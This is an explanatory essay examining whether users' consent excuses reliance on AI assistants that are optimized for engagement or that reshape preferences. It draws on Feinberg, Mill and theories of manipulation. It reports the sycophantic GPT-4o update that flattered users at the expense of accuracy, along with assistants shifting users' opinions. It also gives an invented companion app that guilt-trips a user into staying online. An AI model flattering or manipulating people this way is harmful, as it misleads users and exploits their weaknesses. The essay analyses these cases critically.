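# Consent to reliance on AI that is optimized for engagement or shapes preferences

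## The argument from consent and the systems it concerns

Reliance on AI means regularly leaving a task, a judgment or an emotional need to an AI system. Some people rely on a chatbot for help with letters, others for answers to medical questions or for company. Reliance becomes dependence when the habit would be hard or harmful to give up. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review guided by more than 100 experts, says that at least 700 million people were using the leading AI systems every week by early 2026. Some "AI companions", chatbots designed for emotionally engaging conversation, had tens of millions of users.

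One reply to worries about where reliance on these AI systems leads, for individuals or for humanity, is that people chose it. This reply appeals to consent, a person's permission or acceptance, which changes what others may do to them or whom they can blame for the result. If a patient gives permission, a surgeon does them no wrong by making a cut that would otherwise be an assault.

### The argument

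Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument from consent runs as follows.

1. Adults may choose to rely on AI.
2. A harm that a person voluntarily accepts does not wrong that person.
3. People are choosing to rely on AI.
4. So the dependence that results is no wrong to them, and perhaps no catastrophe.

The second premise is an old legal maxim, *volenti non fit injuria*: no wrong is done to someone who is willing. It depends on the difference between harms and wrongs. A boxer with a broken nose has been harmed, because he is worse off, but an opponent who kept to the rules has not wronged him.

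People in the AI industry have made this argument. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that OpenAI's staff debated in 2020 whether Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends, should keep using the company's language model. Some thought it risky, while others held that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, went further in a 2025 podcast interview when asked how to keep people's relationships with AI healthy. When an outsider thinks a habit is bad but the person finds it really valuable, he said, "most of the time in my experience, they're right and you're wrong" (quoted by 404 Media). The second group at OpenAI was defending a right to choose, even badly, whereas Zuckerberg was making an empirical claim that users are usually the better judges of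 what is good for them, which could be false for some products.

There is a gap between the premises. The maxim covers only harms that people accept voluntarily, and the third premise is merely that people choose. Voluntariness is the degree to which a choice is the chooser's own, free of defects such as ignorance, pressure, manipulation or compulsion. Someone who signs a contract that a fraudster has misdescribed does choose to sign, and the signature is still no defence for the fraudster. So the question to test is whether the choice to rely on AI is voluntary when a company has selected the system for holding attention or winning approval, or when the system changes what its users want. (How voluntary is voluntary enough is a question for which the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg devised a test.)

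### Desired dystopias

The words "perhaps no catastrophe" extend the argument beyond individual users. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would qualify, and so would an unrecoverable dystopia, "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". Ord sorts such dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them, a scheme summarized in the EA Forum's entry. Some people want an enforced dystopia and impose it on the rest, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia, but it persists because each person's best response to what everyone else does contributes to a result that is bad for all. Most inhabitants of a desired dystopia want it.

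A world that people want can still be a dystopia because the term refers to how little value the world contains, and people can be wrong about that. The EA Forum entry uses an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a society hands its work over to digital minds that turn out to have no conscious experience. The society appears to thrive but contains nobody whose welfare matters. The example is extreme and a poor fit for consent, since nobody is left to be glad or sorry. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a case closer to ordinary reliance, in which an AI far more intelligent than today's offers people relief from the fatigue of making decisions, and they let it decide what to eat, whom to date, which job to take and how to vote. The paper calls these people "happy slaves", after Don Herzog's 1989 book on consent theory.

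If the argument from consent is entirely sound, there are hardly any desired dystopias, at least where people have accepted the arrangement voluntarily. But its last step is weaker than the rest, because consent removes a complaint without adding value to a world that lacks it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), takes as a premise that the "permanent and unintentional" disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe. The word "unintentional" leaves open the case where people choose it. But his working definition of such a catastrophe is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilization could realistically reach, with no exemption for events people agreed to. By that standard, a freely chosen dependence could be a catastrophe that wronged nobody. Readers who think a good future is simply one in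 which people get what they want will resist this conclusion, and for them the origin of those wants matters a great deal. Whether a whole society can consent to dependence is a separate question.

### How companies train recommenders and chat assistants

A recommender is a system that picks which posts, videos or products a person sees. The social network X (2026) has published the code of its main feed with a description of how it works. A model takes in what a user has liked, answered and shared before, and predicts, for every candidate post, the probability of 15 actions. They include liking, replying, clicking, lingering on the post, blocking its author and reporting it. The feed then ranks posts mainly by a weighted sum:

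score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. In an invented example, a like is worth 1, a reply 10 and a block −50. A post with a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a block scores 0.10 + 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.25. A pleasanter post, with chances of 15%, 0.5% and 0.02%, scores 0.15 + 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.19 and ranks lower. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting the more irritating post to rank higher. The score accounts for annoyance that leads a user to click "block", but not for whether the user was glad the next day to have spent the evening there.

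Other companies optimize for longer-term behavior than the next click. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, describe a method used at Pinterest, a site for saving and sharing images. Their ideal target is whether a user comes back within a set time, but returns are too rare and too delayed to train on directly, so they looked for earlier signs. Among users who had been active on at most one day in each of two weeks, about 4% became active on three or more days in each of the following two. Saving images and exploring related ones in depth predicted this increase, while quick, shallow browsing did not once they adjusted for how much each person had seen. Rewarding the recommender for the deeper behavior raised both engagement and return visits in live tests, and Pinterest now uses the method in its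 home feed, search and notifications. Wang and colleagues warn that optimizing immediate engagement alone could hurt "long-term user value". Their approach improves on counting clicks, but it still measures that value by whether people come back.

Developers train chat assistants in stages. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's procedure. Engineers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a reward function gives each one a numerical score, and an update makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

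Part of that score usually comes from human preferences. Raters compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. Because raters cannot judge millions of answers, developers train a preference model to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r, and in the standard version the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. Developers then use these predictions to train the assistant. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that developers should offer a mode optimized for long-term well-being, grant that this works well where a rater can judge success immediately, as with working code or a clear explanation. They are concerned about advice on relationships and hard decisions, where the answer a person likes may not be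 the one that serves them, and the difference may take months to show.

Users' reactions can also enter the score. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, with an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was markedly sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. OpenAI concluded that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. Users' approval also influenced which version the company released. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing four employees, report that OpenAI tested candidate versions on some users, who preferred one known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone said HH felt off. OpenAI released it anyway and withdrew it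 within days.

Engagement optimization means training or selecting a system by how much people use it, return to it or approve of it in the moment. The HH episode involved both training and selection of this kind, but the same may not be true of every assistant. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and fit with its published rules among its reward signals, along with whether users like the answers. Its spokesperson told the New York Times that people's returning shows the product is "useful enough to come back to", which is a fair point, since people also return to good dictionaries. How weak the argument from consent is therefore depends on the product and on how heavily its maker weighs approval and return.

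### Exploited weaknesses and altered wants

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier post on the same episode, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with one kind of threat to voluntariness but might do nothing about another.

Engagement optimization can exploit a weakness without changing what a person wants. A man who wants to be asleep by eleven keeps chatting until one because every answer ends with an inviting question. He still wants the sleep and will say so in the morning, and a company that measured regret would find some. Preference shaping, in which a system changes what its users want, whether or not anyone intended it, is harder to detect. If after a year of such evenings the man no longer cares much about sleep, or about the friends he used to see, he will report that he is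 satisfied. But he will be judging his long-term satisfaction by wants that the system altered.

Bengio and colleagues divide autonomy into agency and authenticity, which fits the distinction between optimizing for engagement and shaping preferences. Agency is the opportunity, ability and freedom to act on one's choices, and the man who stays up late has lost some of it. Authenticity is having values and motives that are genuinely one's own. Preference shaping puts authenticity in doubt but doesn't rule it out, since teachers and friends also change what people want and usually do them no wrong. The two threats can occur together, because a person who has come to want the assistant more will return more, and training on return visits rewards whatever caused the change. But preference shaping can also occur without optimization for engagement, since an assistant trained only for accuracy might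 still change a user's tastes.

### Maya, and what she agreed to

An invented user makes the distinctions easier to follow. Maya starts using a chat assistant to draft awkward messages to her landlord and a colleague, which it does well. Over the next two years she begins to ask it what she should say, then whether she should say anything. By the end she consults it on most personal decisions, including a job offer and a quarrel with her sister. When a friend later asks whether this bothers her, Maya says that she is glad of it, that she is calmer than she used to be, and that she would do it all again. The assistant's developer trains it partly on users' ratings and chooses between versions partly by how many people return. Nothing in the example implies that the assistant's advice was bad.

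The argument from consent treats Maya as having consented. There are at least four things she might have consented to.

- First use. She plainly agreed to this. She wanted help with messages and had a fair idea of what she would get.
- Continued use. She opened the app again each day, and nobody made her. Usage figures record this kind of choice, and on their own they record nothing else.
- Being influenced. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which a chatbot that helped people write shifted the opinions in their texts, and the writers' own opinions too, toward those the model suggested. Something like it may have happened to Maya while she was still only drafting messages, and she could hardly have agreed to it without knowing that it might.
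- Lasting dependence. Maya never faced this as a choice.

*Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a proposal for governing humanlike chatbots, addresses the missing choice by observing that each act of delegation is small but together they amount to "a transfer of agency". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that each decision to use the assistant can be rational on its own, yet each makes acting without it slightly harder. Maya can delete the app, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which discusses organizations and whole societies, argues that a nominal right to withdraw matters less than whether delegation "remains reversible in practice". For Maya, that would mean being able to weigh a job offer by herself, or with her sister, without more difficulty than she could bear.

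*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) studied which everyday and work tasks people would leave to AI agents, and found that they weighed the value of doing an activity themselves as well as the benefits and risks of automating it. That counts in favor of the argument from consent, because it suggests that Maya could have thought about what she would lose. But people in the study considered one task at a time, as Maya did. The argument depends on her having consented to the dependence that all those tasks added up to, and the only sign that she did is her saying, two years later, that she is glad.

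## Feinberg's test of whether a choice is voluntary enough

Ordinary choices involve some ignorance, haste or pressure, so if only perfect consent counted, hardly anyone would have consented to anything. In *Harm to Self*, part of his study of what the state may make criminal, Feinberg (1986) asked how voluntary a choice must be before other people have to leave it alone, even if they think it foolish. He concluded that the more a person stands to lose, the more voluntary the choice must be. Maya stood to lose very little when she first asked for help with a message to her landlord, and possibly a good deal two years later.

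### Soft and hard paternalism

Feinberg opposed hard paternalism, the view that the state may sometimes protect competent adults even from their fully voluntary choices. He accepted soft paternalism, under which the state may prevent self-harming conduct "when but only when that conduct is substantially nonvoluntary", or temporarily while it finds out whether it is. He disliked the name because a soft paternalist asks only whether a choice is really the person's own, not whether it is prudent.

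In one of Feinberg's examples, a drunk and ill-informed man agrees to another man's dangerous proposal. Others may stop the deal that night. If he agrees again the next morning, sober and with all the facts, only hard paternalism could justify stopping it, and the other man will not have wronged him if things go badly. Maya's case also has two parties, since she consents to what a company's product does to her. Feinberg gives consenting to someone else's act the same moral standing as doing the thing oneself, so the same test applies to both.

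A foolish choice can pass Feinberg's test because, as he put it, "one can be quite voluntarily unreasonable". He thinks a smoker who knows the medical facts and prefers the pleasure is choosing unreasonably, but the choice is still the smoker's own.

### The perfectly voluntary choice

Feinberg had set a higher standard in his 1971 article "Legal Paternalism", reprinted in his *Social Philosophy*. There he counted a risk as fully voluntary when the person taking it knows all the relevant facts and is under no pressure or compulsion. This was close to what Aristotle called deliberate choice, which requires time, information and a clear head. By 1986 Feinberg thought it a mistake to hold every choice to that standard. So few acts would meet it that others could interfere almost at will, and soft paternalism would hardly differ in practice from hard. Aristotle's broader notion of a voluntary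 act would not work either, because it includes acts done under a tyrant's threats and even the acts of drunkards and animals.

*Harm to Self* lists what a perfectly voluntary choice would require.

- Competence. The chooser is not an infant, insane, severely intellectually disabled or comatose.
- No coercion or duress, whether from a threat, a natural danger or a hard bargainer in a much stronger position.
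- No subtler manipulation. Feinberg's examples are subliminal suggestion, post-hypnotic suggestion and "sleep-teaching".
- No ignorance or mistaken belief about the circumstances, or about the likely consequences of each alternative.
- No temporarily distorting circumstances, such as impulse, fatigue, agitation, a powerful passion or mood, drugs, pain, neurotic compulsion or severe time pressure.

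Feinberg did not expect anyone to satisfy the whole list, and he found exceptions to nearly every item. Juries reach voluntary verdicts under a time limit, and people in love marry voluntarily. Someone who loses a bet can have placed it voluntarily, despite a false belief about the outcome. Ignorance matters only if it produced the choice. Feinberg borrowed from Aristotle the distinction between choosing *in* ignorance, where knowing more would not have changed the choice, and choosing *by reason of* ignorance.

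### A standard that rises with the harm

The more serious or likely the harm a person risks, the more voluntary the choice must be. A 50% chance of serious injury requires a more voluntary choice than a 20% chance does. If a man spreads cherry jam on his toast thinking it is strawberry, nobody may restrain him. If he shakes arsenic on his eggs, a bystander must step in and find out whether he knows what he is doing.

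A choice must also be more voluntary the harder it is to reverse, because nobody can later correct a mistake about whether the person really chose. Feinberg's example is the decision to start taking an addictive drug. Someone who doesn't know that the drug is addictive, or believes that he won't become addicted, does not choose voluntarily enough. Nor does someone who expects a stable habit, like a coffee drinker's, when he will need ever larger doses. Even a person who can recite the risks may have only a "dim cognitive awareness" of them, so Feinberg suggests that he visit advanced addicts first. If he knows the risks, has made such a visit and still wants the drug, Feinberg leaves the choice to him.

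An observer's opinion that the pleasure isn't worth the danger must not raise the standard, because that would bring in hard paternalism under another name. Not knowing of a safer way to get the same thing does count, since it is a kind of ignorance.

Whether a choice is voluntary also depends on the background we compare it with. Feinberg imagines a prisoner, nine years into a fifty-year sentence, who can leave after ten if he spends a year as a subject in a dangerous medical experiment. Compared with ordinary life, his agreement is not voluntary, because the prospect of forty more years in prison puts almost as much pressure on him as a gunman would. Taking prison as given, it is voluntary, provided that nobody drugs, threatens or deceives him. The right comparison depends on the purpose. We take his situation as given when judging how sensibly or bravely he behaved, but we normally compare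 it with ordinary life when deciding whether an agreement binds him or clears someone else of blame.

### The unsafe bridge and the slavery contract

Two cases from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) bear on choices that may end the power to choose again. In one, an official sees a man about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe and has no time to warn him. Mill says the official may seize the man without infringing his liberty, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". Feinberg points out that the official is only presuming this. Once the man has heard the warning, he may cross if he likes.

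In the other case a man sells himself into slavery, and Mill holds that the law should treat the contract as void. The seller may understand exactly what he is doing. Mill argues that we let people dispose of their own lives for the sake of their liberty, but this man gives up all future use of his liberty in a single act. Mill saw that this reasoning could apply more widely, but added that ordinary life constantly requires people to accept some limits on their freedom.

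Feinberg could not adopt Mill's reason for opposing the slavery contract. Pope (2002), in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*, quotes him as saying that when others interfere for the sake of a person's future options, "it is still a violation of his personal sovereignty". The philosopher Richard Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, infers that the right to choose, understood this way, includes a right to give up some or all of one's later freedom. Feinberg can still object that an irrevocable surrender of freedom calls for the strictest standard of voluntariness. He also notes that when such bargains ruin people, the public must either abandon them or rescue them at great cost.

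The bridge case thus requires a warning while the person can still turn back. For the slavery contract, Mill holds that even well-informed consent is not enough, while Feinberg holds that it could be, if there were very good evidence that the consent was well informed. Maya's dependence is only partly like the contract. Nobody will hold her to it, and she has given up only some of her independence, which she can perhaps recover. She is therefore among the people who, in Mill's view, must accept some limits as part of ordinary life. Someone who could no longer manage without the assistant, and had no way of relearning how, would be closer to the contract case.

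### Maya's first use and her lasting dependence

When Maya first used the writing assistant, she was a competent adult, nobody threatened her, and nothing in the story suggests subliminal tricks. She may have been anxious about her landlord, but Feinberg remarks that a severe headache can spoil a person's consent to a complicated contract without making it any less voluntary to take an aspirin. Similarly, someone nervous about a letter can voluntarily get help with it. Maya didn't know that a writing assistant can shift its user's opinions, but she would probably have used it for that letter even if she had known, so her choice didn't depend on her ignorance. The harm she risked that day was small and easy to undo, so a low standard of voluntariness is appropriate, and her choice meets it.

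Lasting dependence calls for a high standard of voluntariness only if it is a serious loss. Suppose it is, and that Maya can no longer weigh a job offer without great distress, either alone or with her sister, and would need years to recover the ability.

She is still competent, because being out of practice at making decisions is far from the severe impairment Feinberg has in mind. Whether the company has manipulated her depends on how manipulation is defined, which is disputed. Feinberg's examples of manipulation all work without the person noticing, so they fit an assistant that quietly shifts opinions better than one that openly flatters.

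Nobody coerces her, although the prisoner's case shows that a person's circumstances can put pressure on a choice. If we take her present situation as given, asking the assistant about the job offer is sensible and voluntary. But in the argument from consent, her agreement is meant to show that the company did not wrong her, and for that purpose her situation should be compared with ordinary life. A woman who cannot face the decision without the app is choosing under more pressure than she was two years earlier, and the product helped to create that pressure.

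Feinberg's test detects ignorance much better than it detects preference shaping. His list includes temporarily distorting circumstances, which may make Maya's choices less voluntary on particular evenings, when she consults the assistant while tired or upset about her sister. But two years of gradual change are not temporary, and the list has no heading for a lasting change in what a person values. Feinberg suggests that in most contexts voluntariness depends mainly on whether a choice faithfully expresses the person's "settled values and preferences". If the assistant has altered Maya's values and preferences, her choices may faithfully express the altered ones.

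Maya's choice fails the test because of her ignorance. Feinberg observes that the same conduct can be voluntary when described narrowly but not when described broadly. A man who doesn't know that his salt container holds arsenic voluntarily shakes the container but does not voluntarily poison himself. Maya voluntarily asked about the landlord, the colleague and the job offer. A broader description of the same two years is that she gave up deciding for herself, and she didn't choose that, because she had no idea it was happening. She is like the drug user who doesn't know that the drug is addictive.

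That verdict needs a qualification, because Feinberg's view depends on how certain the danger is. He lets a person's mistake about the facts cancel voluntariness when others know of the danger with near certainty, but he is more lenient when there is only expert opinion, at least toward people who have studied the matter. He would let a maverick scientist who has spent ten years developing a pair of wings test them on himself, even though he is unlikely to succeed. Nobody can say with near certainty how an assistant will affect a particular user. A user who had heard that dependence was possible and took the chance would therefore have a good claim to have gambled voluntarily, but Maya did not know she was taking a risk.

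Maya's later satisfaction cannot supply a choice she never made. As Arneson explains, voluntariness in Feinberg's sense is a feature of the choice at the time it is made. Older smokers' regret about starting, for example, does not show that they started involuntarily. Maya's satisfaction could, however, lead to a new choice. If she learned what had happened and still wanted to go on, she would be like the man who agrees again when sober. Her new choice would have to meet the high standard even under whatever pressure her dependence now puts on her.

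### Habit and craving

Maya probably keeps opening the app mostly out of habit, and Feinberg does not treat habit as a defect. He discusses motorcyclists who admit that they ought to wear a helmet but never get round to it, and he reminds readers that they too often do the convenient thing only out of "laziness, indifference, inertial habit, or short-term self-indulgence". People are answerable for those failings. Feinberg also considers weakness of will, in which someone does what he knows at the time to be unreasonable, such as lighting another cigarette. He found it puzzling but thought it was often fully voluntary.

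Compulsion is different, and Feinberg's list includes neurotically compulsive choices. A craving counts as compulsion only if the person could not have resisted it. By this standard, the man who wants to be asleep by eleven but chats until one probably stayed up voluntarily, unless he couldn't stop. That is awkward for critics of engagement optimization, who worry most about such ordinary weaknesses.

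They have two replies. First, nobody profits from the carelessness of Feinberg's motorcyclist or designs for it, whereas a company that cultivates a habit on purpose is open to the charge of manipulation. Second, in the drug example Feinberg focused on the decision to begin, before any craving exists, so what matters is what new users know. If people kept wanting to use an assistant after they stopped liking it, their later use would look more like compulsion, but whether this happens is an empirical question. Feinberg also allows weak-willed people to ask others in advance to restrain them, as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast.

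### Objections

Arneson rejects Feinberg's approach as "a fetish of voluntary choice". He argues that luck can give someone a very good life without careful choices, or bring repeated disasters to someone who always chooses carefully. He imagines a young man, competent and aware of the facts, who wants to die because of a disappointment he knows he will get over. If the choice is voluntary enough, Feinberg must let him carry it out, which Arneson takes to show that Feinberg's approach is badly wrong. Arneson also argues on grounds of fairness that opposition to paternalism looks like "an ideology of the good choosers", because good choosers have little to gain from protection, while poor choosers have a lot to gain and are on average worse off to begin with.

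People who decide badly by themselves may gain the most from an AI assistant's advice, but they may also lose the most to an assistant that its maker trained to keep them coming back. On Arneson's view, whether Maya's life is going better matters more than the quality of her consent.

Somebody then has to judge whether it is going better. Edmundson (2005), in *Comments on Richard Arneson's "Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism"*, grants that Arneson's proposal fits our intuitions about the hypothetical cases, but sees a drawback in its reliance on an "ideal-regarding" concept of a person's interests. If Maya values her calm more than her independence, we could show that she is wrong only by appealing to an ideal she doesn't hold. Grill (2010), in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, criticizes Feinberg without relying on that concept. He says Feinberg doesn't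 let a person's own good count at all as a reason to limit that person's liberty, and argues that this is unreasonable even if people are never mistaken about their own good. Pope reports that Feinberg gave up this position in 1988, conceding in the last volume of the study that paternalist reasons always have some weight, though very little. That might not be enough to justify saving Arneson's young man.

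The philosopher Jason Hanna, who has written a book defending paternalism, rejects the distinction between hard and soft paternalism. In *Hard and Soft Paternalism*, Hanna (2018) examines several ways of drawing it, including Feinberg's, and notes that most anti-paternalist views depend heavily on it. Some people are to blame for their own ignorance, and others prefer it. It is also hard to say what makes a rash decision impaired and not merely imprudent.

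The sliding standard gives this objection some support. The same degree of ignorance doesn't invalidate a choice to eat jam but does invalidate a choice to eat arsenic, which suggests that the verdict depends on the harm rather than on voluntariness. Feinberg answers that he wants to prevent only harms people have not truly chosen, so someone who knowingly eats the arsenic may go ahead. This answer works where full information would settle the matter. It is less convincing for cases in the middle of the scale, such as Maya's dependence, where nobody can say how much a person has to know.

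The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope makes a related accusation in *Is Public Health Paternalism Really Never Justified?* (2005). He argues that Feinberg can do without hard paternalism only because he stretches soft paternalism to cover restrictions that are really hard paternalism. Pope would rather defend such restrictions openly. His dissertation sets seven conditions for them, including strong evidence, a significant harm, a high chance of success and the lack of a less restrictive alternative.

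*Harm to Self* contains evidence for and against Pope's charge. Feinberg imagines a pedestrian who reads the warning on the bridge, hears it again from a policeman and dismisses it as a capitalist plot. He would still stop the man, because the man has not chosen to fall. It is hard to see what Feinberg would accept as a person's own mistake about a known danger, so Pope's charge seems fair here. But Feinberg saw "little promise" in calling riding a motorcycle without a helmet nonvoluntary, even though he thought that helmet laws saved lives and could easily have stretched the word to support them. Anyone who says that Maya did not really choose her dependence can use Pope's charge as a check, by asking whether the same ignorance would cancel her consent to an equally lasting reliance that they approved of, such as reliance on a husband or a church. Feinberg allows the answer to vary with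 how grave, likely and reversible the harm is, but not with whether the critic approves of the reliance.

Anti-paternalists have the opposite worry, that hardly any important choice would pass the test. People take up careers, emigrate and have children without knowing how these will change them. Arneson, in an earlier article written when he was closer to the anti-paternalist side, complained that Feinberg's account made every act involving a mistake nonvoluntary. Feinberg replied that honest errors about disputed facts don't count, and neither do mistakes about one's own values, because having trouble making up one's mind is not a defect of consent. He also presumes an act to be nonvoluntary only if calm and competent people rarely choose it, which is true of cutting off one's own hand but not of using an assistant. Given these replies, most careers and marriages still count as voluntary,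 because everyone knows that the commitment is large. The case is weaker for dependence on an assistant, which can grow without the person noticing any commitment.

### Defective consent and the right to interfere

Even if Maya's consent to dependence was defective, that alone wouldn't justify taking the assistant away from her. Feinberg protects many nonvoluntary choices, allowing interference only when the choice is also dangerous. For example, nobody should stop a drunk man from ordering a ham sandwich, even though his judgment is impaired, because the sandwich is harmless. In *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws*, Pope (2004) regards soft paternalism as morally uncontroversial but still places the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit liberty.

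The purpose of soft paternalism, which is to find out what the person really wants and help bring it about, also limits what it permits. The official at the bridge may hold the man long enough to warn him. Feinberg would have motorcyclists attend a state course with films of collisions and hospital scenes, take a simple test, and then ride as they please. He never thought it right to punish people for endangering themselves nonvoluntarily.

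When two parties are involved and one's consent is defective, the defect counts mainly against the other. If Maya did not validly consent to becoming dependent, the company cannot defend itself by saying she was willing. She would still need evidence that the dependence damaged her interests and that the company was responsible for it. The story contains no evidence of such damage.

A general ban on such assistants would be harder to justify than a remedy for Maya, because it would also stop people who know the risks and accept them. Feinberg faced the same difficulty with cigarettes. He thought the state should constantly remind smokers of the medical facts, and perhaps tax smoking, but that if it banned smoking, it would be telling informed smokers that its judgment of what is worthwhile was better than theirs.

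## When influence on a choice counts as manipulation

Feinberg lists manipulation among the things that make a choice less voluntary, but his examples, such as subliminal suggestion and "sleep-teaching", are little help with a chatbot that flatters people or makes them feel guilty. Philosophers usually describe manipulation as influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. Rational persuasion gives someone reasons to weigh, and coercion leaves them only one sensible option. Much everyday influence is neither, including charm, nagging and flattery, and philosophers disagree about which of it is manipulation.

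Philosophers also disagree about when manipulation is wrong, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) treats as a separate question from what counts as manipulation. Few think it is always wrong, since an interrogator might be justified in manipulating a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. A more common view is that there is normally a moral reason against manipulation, which a good enough purpose can outweigh.

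An invented case helps compare the definitions. At half past eleven, Daniel tells his companion app that he is going to bed. The app replies that it will be lonely without him and begs him to stay a little longer. Daniel knows that he is talking to a program and that he can close it with one tap, but he feels bad about leaving and stays for forty minutes. In this scenario, the app cannot feel lonely, and its maker earns more the longer people stay. Researchers have run experiments on farewell messages of this kind.

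### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, in which someone intentionally affects another person's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. The influence is hidden if the person isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. Lying is one method, but tempting people or playing on their guilt also counts if they don't notice the strategy. Susser and colleagues think concealment matters because people can allow for an influence they know about, whereas a hidden one leads them to act for reasons they can't recognize.

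Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that some manipulation is open. In a case he borrows from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. What he is doing is obvious, but she feels so guilty that she cancels. Klenk adds a digital case in which Zaire, who works in online marketing, knows exactly why she keeps seeing advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She had no plans for children, but she begins to have doubts.

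Susser and colleagues anticipated cases like Janice's. They suspect that an open guilt trip is usually a failed attempt at a hidden one, and that once people know about an influence, they take it into account like any other. This reply doesn't fit Janice's case very well, because she knows about the influence and gives in anyway.

Klenk's further objection doesn't depend on intuitions about Janice. Suppose a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it. If manipulation must be successfully hidden, the salesman did not manipulate this buyer, but only because the buyer was alert. Klenk worries that this view shifts responsibility to the victims and would lead governments to favor educating the public over restraining manipulators. Defenders could say that trying to hide the influence is enough, but Janice's father hides nothing, so his influence still wouldn't count as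 manipulation.

Daniel can see the plea and its purpose, but he may not know why the app used those particular words. If the company found that they worked especially well on lonely men late at night, and Daniel had no easy way to learn this, then part of the influence was hidden. So whether the plea counts as manipulation depends largely on what has to be hidden, which the definition doesn't clearly specify.

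### Trickery and pressure

The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for those states. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and unwarranted suspicion and jealousy. This definition explains why a guilt trip can be manipulative even when its target knows who is causing the guilt, since excessive guilt is still a faulty emotion.

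Janice's father is still a difficult case because he sincerely thinks she ought to feel guilty. Under Noggle's 1996 version, the standard is the influencer's own ideals, so the father did not manipulate her. Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, ask whether the mental state is really faulty, and they could reach the opposite verdict. In Daniel's case, if a company employee wrote the plea, it is manipulation under either version. Guilt would be appropriate if Daniel were leaving a lonely friend, but he isn't, and the employee knew that.

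Trickery does not cover everything people call manipulation. A teenager who nags for a new phone misleads nobody. To cover such cases, some philosophers define manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In an early book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a patient who isn't convinced that he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he doesn't. He could refuse, but it would be awkward. But this definition leaves out a seller who exaggerates a product's advantages without pressing anyone to buy.

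In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), Noggle took up the puzzle of why one word covers two things as different as pressure and trickery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later answered that both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery leads its victim to adopt a faulty belief or emotion, while pressure leads him to act against his better judgment (akrasia, or weakness of will). It is doubtful that pressure always works this way, since Faden's patient might reasonably decide to take a pill to keep his doctor's goodwill.

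Noggle's answer fits Daniel's case well, since Daniel had decided to go to bed and still thought he should. It also helps critics of engagement optimization with a difficulty raised by Feinberg's view that weak-willed choices are often fully voluntary, which implies that a man who stays up too late has mostly himself to blame. Manipulation is a separate item on Feinberg's list, so if someone else deliberately caused the lapse, the choice has a defect that ordinary weakness of will lacks.

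Other philosophers have given up looking for a single definition. Shlomo Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster of features that an influence can have to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary. He also denies that manipulation is typically bad, because he counts the small tactics people use to put each other at ease as manipulation.

### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk defines manipulation as trying to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, without caring whether the method reveals any reasons they have to do so. The manipulator chooses the method because it works. He may know that the other person has good reasons. A parent who tricks a small child into going to bed, for example, knows the child has good reasons to go, but doesn't care whether the trick makes those reasons any clearer to the child.

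In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), Klenk compares manipulation to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A liar wants people to believe something false, whereas bullshitters don't care whether what they say is true. Klenk originally called his view "carelessness" and now calls it "indifference". He explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the older word made readers think of lazy people, when many manipulators plan with great care.

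This definition accounts for the cases of Janice, Zaire and the teenager, and it applies well to companies that choose messages by their results. If Daniel's app had reminded him that a friend's birthday was the next day and he hadn't written a card, it would have given him a reason to stay. But the company would still have manipulated him if it had used the reminder only because reminders keep people online and would have used the plea just as readily.

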